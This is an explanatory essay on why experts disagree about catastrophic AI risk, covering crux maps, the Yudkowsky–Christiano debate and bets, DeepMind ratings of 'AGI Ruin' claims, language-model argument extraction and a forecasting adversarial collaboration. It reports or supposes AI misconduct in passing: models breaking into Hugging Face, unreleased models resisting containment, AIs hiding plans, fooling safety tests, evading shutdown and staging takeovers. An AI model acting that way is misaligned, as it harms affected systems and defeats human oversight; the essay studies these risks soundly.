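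People who agree on a category can still disagree widely. One reader of the classification thought AI was more likely to cause disaster without ever planning to deceive anyone, because training on human approval already rewards answers that mislead people. A member of the team, speaking personally, gave odds of 20 to 1 that a catastrophe from misalignment would involve explicit deception. As they talked, the gap turned out to depend partly on two questions that don't appear in the diagram: what counts as "explicit", and whether people could find such deception by examining the system's internal reasoning.

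### Can a map stay useful?

It is inherently hard to make a crux map both complete and readable. Cottier and Shah left out arrows to keep their map readable, and readers complained about the gaps. MTAIR put the detail back, but its model became hard to use without special software and training. For someone trying to understand a particular disagreement, one module is probably more useful than the whole model.

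Some researchers also reject the way a box is framed. One question in MTAIR is how hard it will be to improve intelligence further once HLMI exists. The AI researcher François Chollet doubts that a runaway increase in intelligence is possible, partly because of how he understands intelligence. If intelligence is a set of separate abilities, there may be no single quantity to improve. His answer to MTAIR's question could look like pessimism about progress when he is objecting to the question. MTAIR tried to represent such views through general assumptions about intelligence, but the results still have to pass through boxes that the team defined. More recent risk modellers have the same difficulty, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes both the structure of catastrophe scenarios and the numbers in them as contested.

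Diagrams also become outdated. In October 2021, a reader asked whether anyone still used the 2019 diagram. Later AI systems have affected some of its hypotheses much more than others.

The largest change concerns whether machine learning scales to AGI. A machine-learning system has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, which makes it much harder to argue that these techniques will stall far below human ability. This strengthens the case for safety research on real models, since that work is more likely to apply to AGI. Experiments may still not be enough, because a method could scale to AGI while nobody understands it well enough to align it.

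The prediction of separate AI services has fared worse. Cottier and Shah described the AI of 2019 as lacking broad capabilities, long-term goals across different subjects, and a lasting, unified identity. Today a single model can write software, do advanced mathematics and hold a conversation, which favours the prediction of integrated systems over that of separate narrow tools. But companies also run many temporary copies of one model as separate agents, and neither "agent" nor "services" describes this arrangement well.

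When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, they showed that AI systems can take harmful actions in the real world. The incident is weaker evidence about whether they have lasting goals of their own. People discovered the break-in, which is mildly encouraging for those who hope to fix problems as they arise. But the inconspicuous failure hypothesis is about failures that people don't notice, so a record of detected incidents can't refute it.

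Progress towards AGI has been fast, but it has come through a long series of increasingly capable models. This is some evidence against a sudden jump before AGI, but it is little help in judging whether one would happen afterwards, when AGI could itself speed up AI research.

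## What appears when arguments are compared claim by claim?

Crux maps don't record which researchers accept each claim, but an exchange in 2022 provided some of that information. In June, Eliezer Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of 43 claims about why AGI is likely to kill everyone. Later that month, Paul Christiano replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which has 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. By August, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team had rated their agreement with Yudkowsky's claims.

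### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Yudkowsky's argument rests mainly on his third claim, that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". Engineers usually learn from failures, but he wrote that once a system can kill everyone, "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". He did not call the problem impossible, and he thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He would have settled for a useful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

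Christiano accepted much of this. He saw a good chance of powerful AI "deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity", thought it could happen in an abrupt coup, and did not expect any existing alignment plan to work without major changes. He also agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But he accused Yudkowsky of conflating this with the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expected researchers to learn a great deal from weaker systems. He worried more that "reality doesn't force us to solve the problem", so companies could build AGI without solving it.

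In claim 13, Yudkowsky predicted that many alignment problems will not appear naturally in systems too weak to be dangerous, and gave deception of the programmers as an example. Christiano answered that researchers can study such deception in advance. His criticism is only partly fair, because Yudkowsky had already written that people could try to produce these problems early, and that anticipating all the dangerous ones and reproducing them correctly "sounds possibly kinda hard". Their disagreement is therefore narrower than it first looks, and concerns how many future problems researchers can reproduce in a laboratory and whether solutions found there will work in a more capable system.

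Yudkowsky and Christiano also used different analogies for AI training. Like the MTAIR team, Yudkowsky compared it to natural selection, which favoured reproduction but produced humans who invented contraception. Christiano preferred to compare it to animal breeding, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thought that people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly, though this might not hold for minds far more capable than ours.

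*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (December 2023) traced the main disagreements to three sources: how quickly AI becomes powerful, whether researchers can align systems built with existing methods, and what kinds of argument people should accept in this debate. People who share every premise can still disagree about how confident to be in a conclusion several steps away. Christiano repeatedly called Yudkowsky overconfident and wanted him either to set out his arguments in full or to make predictions others could check.

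### Eight researchers rate the list

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reports the team's ratings along with anonymous comments. The eight respondents agreed most with nine of the claims, disagreed most with four and were most divided over sixteen. Some examples:

| Claim, with its number in the list | Response | One respondent's comment, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| An unaligned superintelligence could easily take over (2) | Agreement | A lot depends on what counts as "sufficiently high" cognitive power |
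| Accepting correction is unnatural for a system that reasons towards goals (23) | Agreement | Developers can avoid building systems that are so single-minded |
| Someone must use AGI for a "pivotal act" that stops others from building a dangerous one (6) | Disagreement | AGI would be better used to explain the risks or improve regulation |
| A world that survives would probably have a plan by now (42) | Disagreement | Many surviving worlds have no plan |
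| The world can't just decide not to build AGI (4) | Division | Cooperation between Western AI labs might buy enough time |
| Capabilities will grow fast and break many safeguards at once (15) | Division | Fast growth need not be discontinuous |
| No output that humans can check is powerful enough to save the world (30) | Division | Checking an answer is easier than producing it |

Several of the disputed claims depend on one another. If governments and companies can't cooperate to hold back AGI (claim 4), then a weak, safe system won't be enough, because someone else will build a stronger one (claim 5). The people trying to prevent a catastrophe will then have to run a system that could itself kill everyone (claim 9). Some respondents accepted the later claims only if the earlier ones were true. Someone more hopeful about cooperation could reject the whole series, so there are fewer separate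 disputes than disputed claims.

Respondents also often agreed with a claim but doubted that it mattered as much as Yudkowsky thought. He argued in claim 26 that people who discovered a weaker system's plan to kill us would still not know how to build a stronger system without such a plan. Most commenters largely agreed, but one added that conclusive evidence of such a plan would dramatically change the debate about AI risk. The organisers wished they had asked respondents to rate each claim's truth and implications separately.

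People can accept many of the claims and still reject the conclusion. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told interviewer Robert Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will end up with catastrophic goals by default. He still finds the danger plausible enough to justify a lot of work to prevent it.

To protect respondents' anonymity, the organisers sorted each row of ratings from "agree" to "disagree", so readers can't tell whether the same two or three people dissented every time. Eight people from one team are also too few to represent the field. One of the organisers had hoped that other groups would repeat the exercise, but later reported that none seemed to have done so.

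### How suddenly will capabilities arrive?

Yudkowsky debated the speed of AI progress with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In September 2021, after a conversation with Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky responded at Ngo's request to an essay by Christiano. *MIRI Conversations*, a later summary, calls Christiano a gradualist, who expects continuous progress, and Yudkowsky a catastrophist, who expects an abrupt change around the point when AI reaches human level.

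Christiano had proposed a test, predicting that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, so people would see extraordinary changes before annual growth reached 100%. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their discussion, Yudkowsky answers that he expects growth to stay at about 5% until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

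Christiano's argument had two steps. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and the slightly worse one would transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky thought the first step was often true but irrelevant, and rejected the second. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' "brain tech" but far less than 10% of our impact. He also argued that an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would hold back because it might be caught, while one that could hide everything would attack. The weaker AI would come first, perhaps by only a few hours, but would not cause a smaller disaster that could serve as a warning.

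Christiano had already addressed the chimpanzee comparison in his essay. He expected the usefulness of AI to improve more steadily because developers will be trying to make their systems useful, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, because a difference between evolution and AI development doesn't show that AI development will be smooth. He was right about that, but a single case of a small biological change with enormous effects doesn't show that AI will follow the same pattern either.

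They had traced their disagreement to whether small improvements in AI technology lead to small or large changes in AI's effect on the world. Answering that question would not settle how dangerous AI is, since Christiano thinks gradual progress could still end in a coup.

Yudkowsky cited evidence for both sides. In October 2021 he shared a result that he called "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". Two weeks later, in Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), he offered EfficientZero as evidence against Christiano's view. The program had reportedly learned Atari video games from very little practice.

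### The search for a bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a bet that would test their views. Yudkowsky thought a four-year doubling of the economy was less likely than Christiano did, and Christiano was happy to bet on it. But Yudkowsky could win only once the world was too close to ending for the doubling to happen. They also looked for earlier events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement.

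They did disagree about the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded an 8% chance that AI would win a gold medal by 2025, against Yudkowsky's "at least 16%". He proposed to score the result in bits, a measure of how strongly it favours one forecaster over the other:

- If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit.
- If it did not, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

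AI reached the gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. Yudkowsky's gain of one bit means that someone who had given the two forecasters equal weight would now give him twice as much. Christiano had warned against applying this rule mechanically, because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

He had also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he didn't think the contest tested their main disagreement well. He expected continuous progress mainly in fields with heavy investment, and automated theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no past trend to extrapolate.

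In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (April 2026), a writer who is not an alignment researcher reviewed Yudkowsky's claims and concluded that events had matched Christiano's expectations better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano had correctly expected developers to train AI on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine the resulting skills. The writer saw no sharp jump in capabilities so far. One commenter thought the gap between the two men's records was small, and reported that Christiano now gave only a 40% chance to the four-year doubling coming first.

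The writer also complained that phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" made many of Yudkowsky's claims hard to test. Another commenter replied that danger could appear suddenly even if capabilities improved steadily, for instance once a model could fool its safety tests. That is possible, but a long run without disaster can't count against the claims unless someone specifies in advance which systems are sufficiently powerful.

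One argument in the comments led to a measurable question. In claim 8, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI's skills readily spread to tasks its developers don't want it to perform, just as nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. The writer objected that training on software engineering improves that skill much faster than others. A commenter replied that developers can't push one skill far ahead without improving the rest. Both wanted to hear from someone with experience at a leading AI lab, and the writer suggested asking how much of the improvement from software training carries over to other tasks.

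### Extracting arguments with language models

Comparing arguments this way usually requires authors who lay out their claims and opponents willing to answer them. Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, who work at business schools, used language models to compare people who may never have spoken to each other. For *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, they analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. Their method has five steps:

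1. The models summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects.
2. They extract the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. They label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value.
3. They sort the conclusions by topic and attitude, then pair every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one.
4. They ask whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, they look for "divergences", points where the two arguments make incompatible claims.
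5. They call a divergence "derivative" if it would disappear once the speakers settled another one. Otherwise it is a "root".

Two models do the work separately, and a third compares their answers and makes the final decision.

The models found 1,943 relevant conclusions. Of these, 209 concerned existential risk: 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and the rest neutral. The researchers paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions from different speakers, which gave 9,182 pairs, and the models judged that 82% were in real conflict. The figure was 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships, so people on opposite sides of those debates were often talking about different things.

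### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun's and Roman Yampolskiy's estimates of the danger from AI are about as far apart as any. LeCun concluded that catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. He expected AI to improve gradually, starting with systems about as smart as a cat, which would give developers time to add safeguards. He thought that if some AI systems went rogue, people could use others against them. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, any more than they can build a perpetual motion machine. He argued that such a guarantee would require extremely complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more while it kept changing itself.

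The models found seven divergences, three of them roots:

- **A forecast.** Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- **A cause.** Can good AI systems make catastrophic failures recoverable?
- **A fact.** Does the history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies apply to dangers that leave no second chance?

The other four all derived from the forecast. One was a disagreement over analogies, in which LeCun compared AI to jet engines, which engineers made safer through decades of refinement. The researchers added that both men consider human extinction unacceptable, so their disagreement is not about values.

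This summary is useful, but the classification is debatable. In both the causal and the factual root, the models contrast LeCun's claim with the same premise from Yampolskiy, that existential risks leave no second chance. Settling whether people could recover from a failure might therefore resolve both. A person could also accept both conclusions, that nobody can guarantee permanent safety and that the risk is manageable, as most people do with aircraft. If the models counted many such pairs as conflicts, the 82% figure is too high.

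Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether progress would be gradual and whether there would be second chances, though both take the danger far more seriously than LeCun does. Pessimists differ in their reasoning too. Yampolskiy argues that permanent control is effectively impossible, while Yudkowsky says only that people are not on course to achieve it in time.

### What the disagreements are about

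Koçak and colleagues compared the types of root divergence with the types of premise in the arguments. If every type of premise were equally likely to cause disagreement, the two columns would match.

| Type | Share of premises | Share of root divergences |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | about 5% | about 4% |

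Causes and forecasts made up two-thirds of the root disagreements about existential risk. But values accounted for about a third in the debate about AI companions and human relationships, so the method can find disputes about values. In a months-long structured debate between forecasters, values were also not the main source of disagreement about AI risk.

The labels don't fit every dispute. In a comparison of Yudkowsky with the investor Marc Andreessen, one root disagreement was whether arguments for existential risk are testable at all. The models labelled this a disagreement about facts, although it is partly about what should count as evidence. The researchers acknowledge that their categories don't separate these two kinds of disagreement.

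They expect disagreements over forecasts to narrow as evidence accumulates, and those over causes to narrow through research and critical tests. That may take a long time. Christiano and Yudkowsky knew each other's arguments well and were willing to bet, but the only question they found suitable for a bet had little to do with their main dispute.

### How far to trust the method

Two doctoral students checked the extraction step by extracting arguments from 30 summaries themselves, then reviewing the models' versions. In the first round, in November 2025, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. With the output from June 2026, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. But they worked from model-written summaries, not from the interviews. They also did not check whether the models had correctly identified conflicts, labelled divergences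 or separated roots from derivatives, and the main findings depend on those steps.

About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the speaker had not stated. The models inferred these premises on the assumption that the speaker's argument was coherent. They inferred 42.5% of the value premises but only about 9% of the factual ones, so the finding that values matter little depends especially on these inferences.

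The thousands of pairs also provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would, because they all come from the same 193 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions. The excess of causal disagreements remained after the researchers allowed for this, at between 6 and 17 percentage points. But they treated each conclusion as independent, even when one guest had supplied several. They also compared interviews recorded up to eight years apart, so two guests' forecasts may conflict partly because one had seen much more AI progress.

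The guests are public figures whom one host chose to interview, and few are alignment researchers, so the results can't show how common each kind of disagreement is within the field. Guests may also give the reasons they think will persuade listeners, and the researchers caution that these may not be the reasons that led the guests to their views.

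## Can opponents find questions that would settle their disagreement?

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a test of their views on their own and found only one question worth betting on. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people by the hour for a similar search, which lasted eight weeks and had a team of moderators. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reported the results. An article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

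Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The other eleven were safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of this "concerned" group. Participants debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

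The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six were reacting to growing political and public attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had shifted some probability to an AI takeover that leaves people alive.

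The study did not count such a takeover as an existential catastrophe. Its definition covered only extinction and a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary found this confusing, because they thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome.

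### Did the two sides misunderstand each other?

Critics of the 2022 tournament had suggested that its superforecasters never properly absorbed the case for AI risk. To test this, the organisers ended the 2023 project by asking everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group described the sceptics' arguments much as the sceptics did themselves: extinction needs many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics described the concerned group's case equally well, including the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to be careless.

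Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding in their summary and "strong evidence" in their conclusion. "Moderate" is the better word because the organisers judged the match themselves, and a person can summarise an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

Arguments do change the minds of people who haven't heard them. At the 2026 Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Kestin and Soares also asked how much people already knew about the subject. The audience heard a 13-minute talk by Soares, a longer conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and a round of questions.

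| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The better informed may have changed their estimates less because they had already taken the arguments into account. Higher starting estimates are a less likely explanation, since familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates before the event. The evidence is limited because only ten people described themselves as experts, and two of them account for that group's whole change. People also rated their familiarity after the event, when those who had just changed their minds might have felt they had known little.

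The same reasoning applies to the 2023 project. Its participants had met many of the arguments before, and the sceptics read more about AI risk to prepare, so eight weeks of debate may have offered them little new. It is also fairly common for participants in such projects to keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

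### Scoring a crux

The project's second possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. Organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. They turned the best into 37 questions, 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour. All but one had a deadline around 2030.

For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers then calculated each participant's probability of catastrophe if the answer was no, using the rule that a coherent person's current belief must equal the average of their two possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely they think each answer is.

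The first score, value of information (VOI), measures how much a person expects an answer to change their own belief. Let U be an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and let C be a "yes" answer to the crux question. P(U|C) is the person's probability of U given C.

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U))

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between a new belief p and an old belief q:

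KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The logarithms are to base 10. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, and KL is how much they would expect that score to improve if they replaced q with p, assuming p is right. Many participants gave very low probabilities, and the researchers thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%, so they chose a logarithmic measure.

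In one of the report's examples, a person puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% and the chance that a crux resolves yes at 20%. A yes would lower their catastrophe estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%.

- If yes: KL(0.062, 0.25) ≈ 0.0536
- If no: KL(0.297, 0.25) ≈ 0.0025
- VOI ≈ 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0127

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would give this person the maximum VOI, about 0.244. The crux provides about 5% of that. The best question for each concerned participant typically provided a similar share, while each sceptic's best question typically provided almost 10% of a much smaller maximum.

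These percentages depend on the scale. Measured in percentage points, the person in the example expects to move, on average, 7.5 points up or down after learning the answer to the crux, and 37.5 after learning the answer to the main question. The crux is then worth 20% of the maximum instead of 5%.

### What would change each side's mind

The table gives median answers for some of the questions. Each median may come from a different person, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

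| By 2030… | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if yes / no: concerned | Risk if yes / no: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of AI risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
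| the median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1.00% / 0.02% |
| top superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

Among the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. A change of mind by three of the five alignment researchers (Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Shah and Neel Nanda) would not have changed the median sceptic's view at all. Participants probably meant that they would take a change among their peers as a sign of convincing new evidence, not that they would copy them.

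Apart from the opinions of their peers, the concerned group cared most about war between major powers, progress on alignment and what evaluators find. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Some popular topics were useless as cruxes because the median person on both sides would not have changed their risk estimate on learning, for example, that US economic growth had averaged 4% a year or that the government had made safety testing compulsory. In the institute's data, published as *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic under the alias Eve put the risk at 3% and would have kept it there after a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks, so that question had a VOI of zero for Eve.

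The ranking is unreliable, especially for the sceptics. When the researchers redrew their samples at random to test how much depended on which 11 people took part, the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise. Answers also changed with the time people spent on them. Asked about the risk if a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI happened, the median concerned participant put it at 37% in ten-minute forecasts but 17% in hour-long ones, which was below the group's starting estimate.

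### Why a shared crux is hard to find

A question can be informative to both people and still leave them equally far apart. The second score, value of discrimination (VOD), therefore measures how much an answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people. If their probabilities of catastrophe are a and b, the gap is

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

and the score is

VOD = D now − [w × D if yes + (1 − w) × D if no]

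The weight w combines the two people's probabilities for the crux by taking the geometric mean of their odds and converting it back into a probability. A positive VOD means that the two people should end up closer together on average, and a negative one means that they should end up further apart.

The best shared crux was the question about evaluators. It named ARC Evals, an organisation now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and allowed for similar projects. Of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, 49 had some version of this question as their best. For a typical pair, Blake and Yael, the figures were:

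| | Chance of yes | Risk now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The compromise weight on a yes is about 22%. D is 0.493 now and would be 0.696 after a yes or 0.401 after a no, so its expected value is 0.466, a little over 5% lower than now. Rosenberg and colleagues applied that percentage to the present gap of 22.7 points and reported an expected narrowing of about 1.2 points. Averaging the percentage-point gaps directly gives a narrowing of about 1.0 points. By either calculation, the best question that 22 people found in eight weeks would be expected to leave about 95% of the disagreement in place.

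Simple algebra shows why. Suppose A thinks the answer to the crux is yes with probability a, and B thinks so with probability b. B will believe Y if the answer is yes and N if it is no.

- B's belief now: b × Y + (1 − b) × N
- What A expects B to believe later: a × Y + (1 − a) × N
- The change A expects in B: (a − b) × (Y − N)

On average, A expects no change in A's own belief, because a coherent person who expected to become more worried would be more worried already. So A can expect the two of them to converge only if A expects B to move. That requires A and B to disagree about how likely the crux is to be true, and B's view of the risk to depend heavily on whether it is.

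Blake expects Yael to move by (0.15 − 0.315) × (30.5 − 19.4), or about −1.8 points. Yael expects Blake to rise by 0.004 points. If the probabilities for the crux stayed the same, Yael's forecast would have to be something like 70% after a yes and 1% after a no for Blake to expect half the gap to disappear. Few people's view of the whole century depends that much on one event before 2030.

The same formula explains why some cruxes widen disagreements. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, gave a 20% chance that the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Riley's estimate would drop to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic whose estimate was practically zero, gave only a 1% chance that the researchers would halve theirs. Claire should therefore expect Riley's estimate to rise by about 3.6 percentage points.

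A single question can sometimes resolve a large disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that two people who had such a question would already disagree less, which is too strong a general rule. In the example of the two invented researchers who disagreed only about whether AI capabilities would jump suddenly, the first would expect the second to move by (0.8 − 0.1) × (40 − 5) = 24.5 points, which is their entire disagreement. The participants in this study didn't have such a crux. They disagreed about what events would mean as well as how likely those events were. Ten participants thought world economic growth above 15% in a single year by 2070 would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it would be neither.

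Very low estimates also limit how much people can expect their views to change. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't coherently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will later be 1% or above. Their estimate may still change a lot if something happens that they thought very unlikely.

### Which cruxes have moved since 2023?

At least one question already has an answer. It asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the open problems on David Hilbert's list of 1900, or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis, which AI proved in 2026, is on both lists. The sceptics had put the chance of a yes at 20%, and the concerned group at 10%. But neither side had expected the answer to matter much, and the concerned group's median forecast was slightly lower given a yes than given a no. A major advance in capabilities can therefore do little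 to settle this disagreement.

Another question was whether AI would forecast better than a team of superforecasters in 2030. Alexander reports that AI systems already match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, which points towards a yes. Both groups said a yes would make them somewhat more worried. A third question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it had sought power. Autonomous hacking was listed as a form of power-seeking, so the break-in at Hugging Face seems to meet that condition, but not the one about the developers' response.

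The evidence on the evaluators' question has moved towards a yes. The break-in is part of that evidence, and company staff also told Mills that unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. These reports don't settle the question, because an evaluator has to conclude that AI can do all three things, either in the real world or in a close simulation. People may also dispute the wording. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought one version of a condition was much harder to meet than the others and would take a team of human engineers.

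Most of the expected convergence came from a no, where years pass without dangerous abilities appearing and the concerned group becomes less worried. After a yes, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, but Yael's would rise too, and the gap between Yael and Blake would grow from about 23 percentage points to 30. Some concerned participants said a yes would reassure them instead, because it would mean that evaluators had caught the danger in time.

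All this assumes that people will react as they predicted, and there is already reason to doubt that. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of the political response to AI. The researchers also never asked participants what they would believe if a question resolved "no". They calculated this from the participants' other answers, so a careless answer there would have distorted the result.

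### Conditional trees

The collaboration scored each question separately, although several of these events would probably happen together. For example, an AI that can evade shutdown is more likely in a world where AI can also write and release better AI. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method that accounts for such links. They asked experts to build a simplified Bayesian network, a branching diagram in which the best next question can depend on the answer to the last one.

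Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. They choose a first question that they think has a 25% chance of being answered "yes". A "yes" would raise their estimate to 25%, and a "no" would lower it to 5%. On the "yes" branch, they might next ask whether governments agree to strict controls. If they think the chance of agreement is 50%, agreement might lower their estimate to 10% and failure might raise it to 40%. On the "no" branch, the same question might make almost no difference, so they would choose another. Two people can then compare their trees to find the branch where they disagree.

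The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. Its ultimate question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on a public forecasting site, let anyone forecast this outcome and the four earlier events that the study had found most informative. It also paired each event with the ultimate question, so that forecasters could estimate the risk both if the event happened and if it did not.

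A tree also lets people borrow each other's reasoning. The online essay *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* proposes that people take someone else's breakdown of a problem and fill in their own probabilities, since correcting a flawed model is much easier than inventing one. But only one path through a tree comes true, so nobody can check the forecasts on the other branches. There is also little evidence on how accurate people are at conditional forecasts of any kind.

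### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The third possible explanation was that the groups expected different outcomes in the longer term. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Chance of a bad outcome from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
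|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

These are medians, so the rows for the separate periods don't add up exactly to the last row. The concerned group expects nearly all of the danger to come this century, while the sceptics expect it to be spread over the whole millennium.

The question both widened the range of outcomes and lengthened the period. For outcomes before 2100, the wider range cut the ratio between the groups' estimates from more than 150 to less than five, but increased the gap from 20 to 27 percentage points. The longer period brought the gap down to 10 points. The groups may also have had different disasters in mind. The sceptics' median for AI deliberately causing extinction before 2100 was 0.02%, against the other group's 12%, but their median for a collapse in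 well-being through human misuse of AI was 4%, against 2%.

The two groups disagreed about timing even though both thought powerful AI was likely to arrive by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by then AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics did not expect this until 2450. Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that companies or governments might hold powerful AI back. They gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI before 2100 but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

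Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years, so the figures of 30% and 40% are weak evidence about the actual danger. They are better evidence that the sceptics take AI seriously. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity justified the same policy response. This fits the earlier evidence that values are not the main source of disagreement about catastrophe.

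### Different starting points

The last explanation was that the groups reason differently about the world in general. Both thought that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humanity, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within decades, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would keep living safely beside something much more intelligent than themselves.

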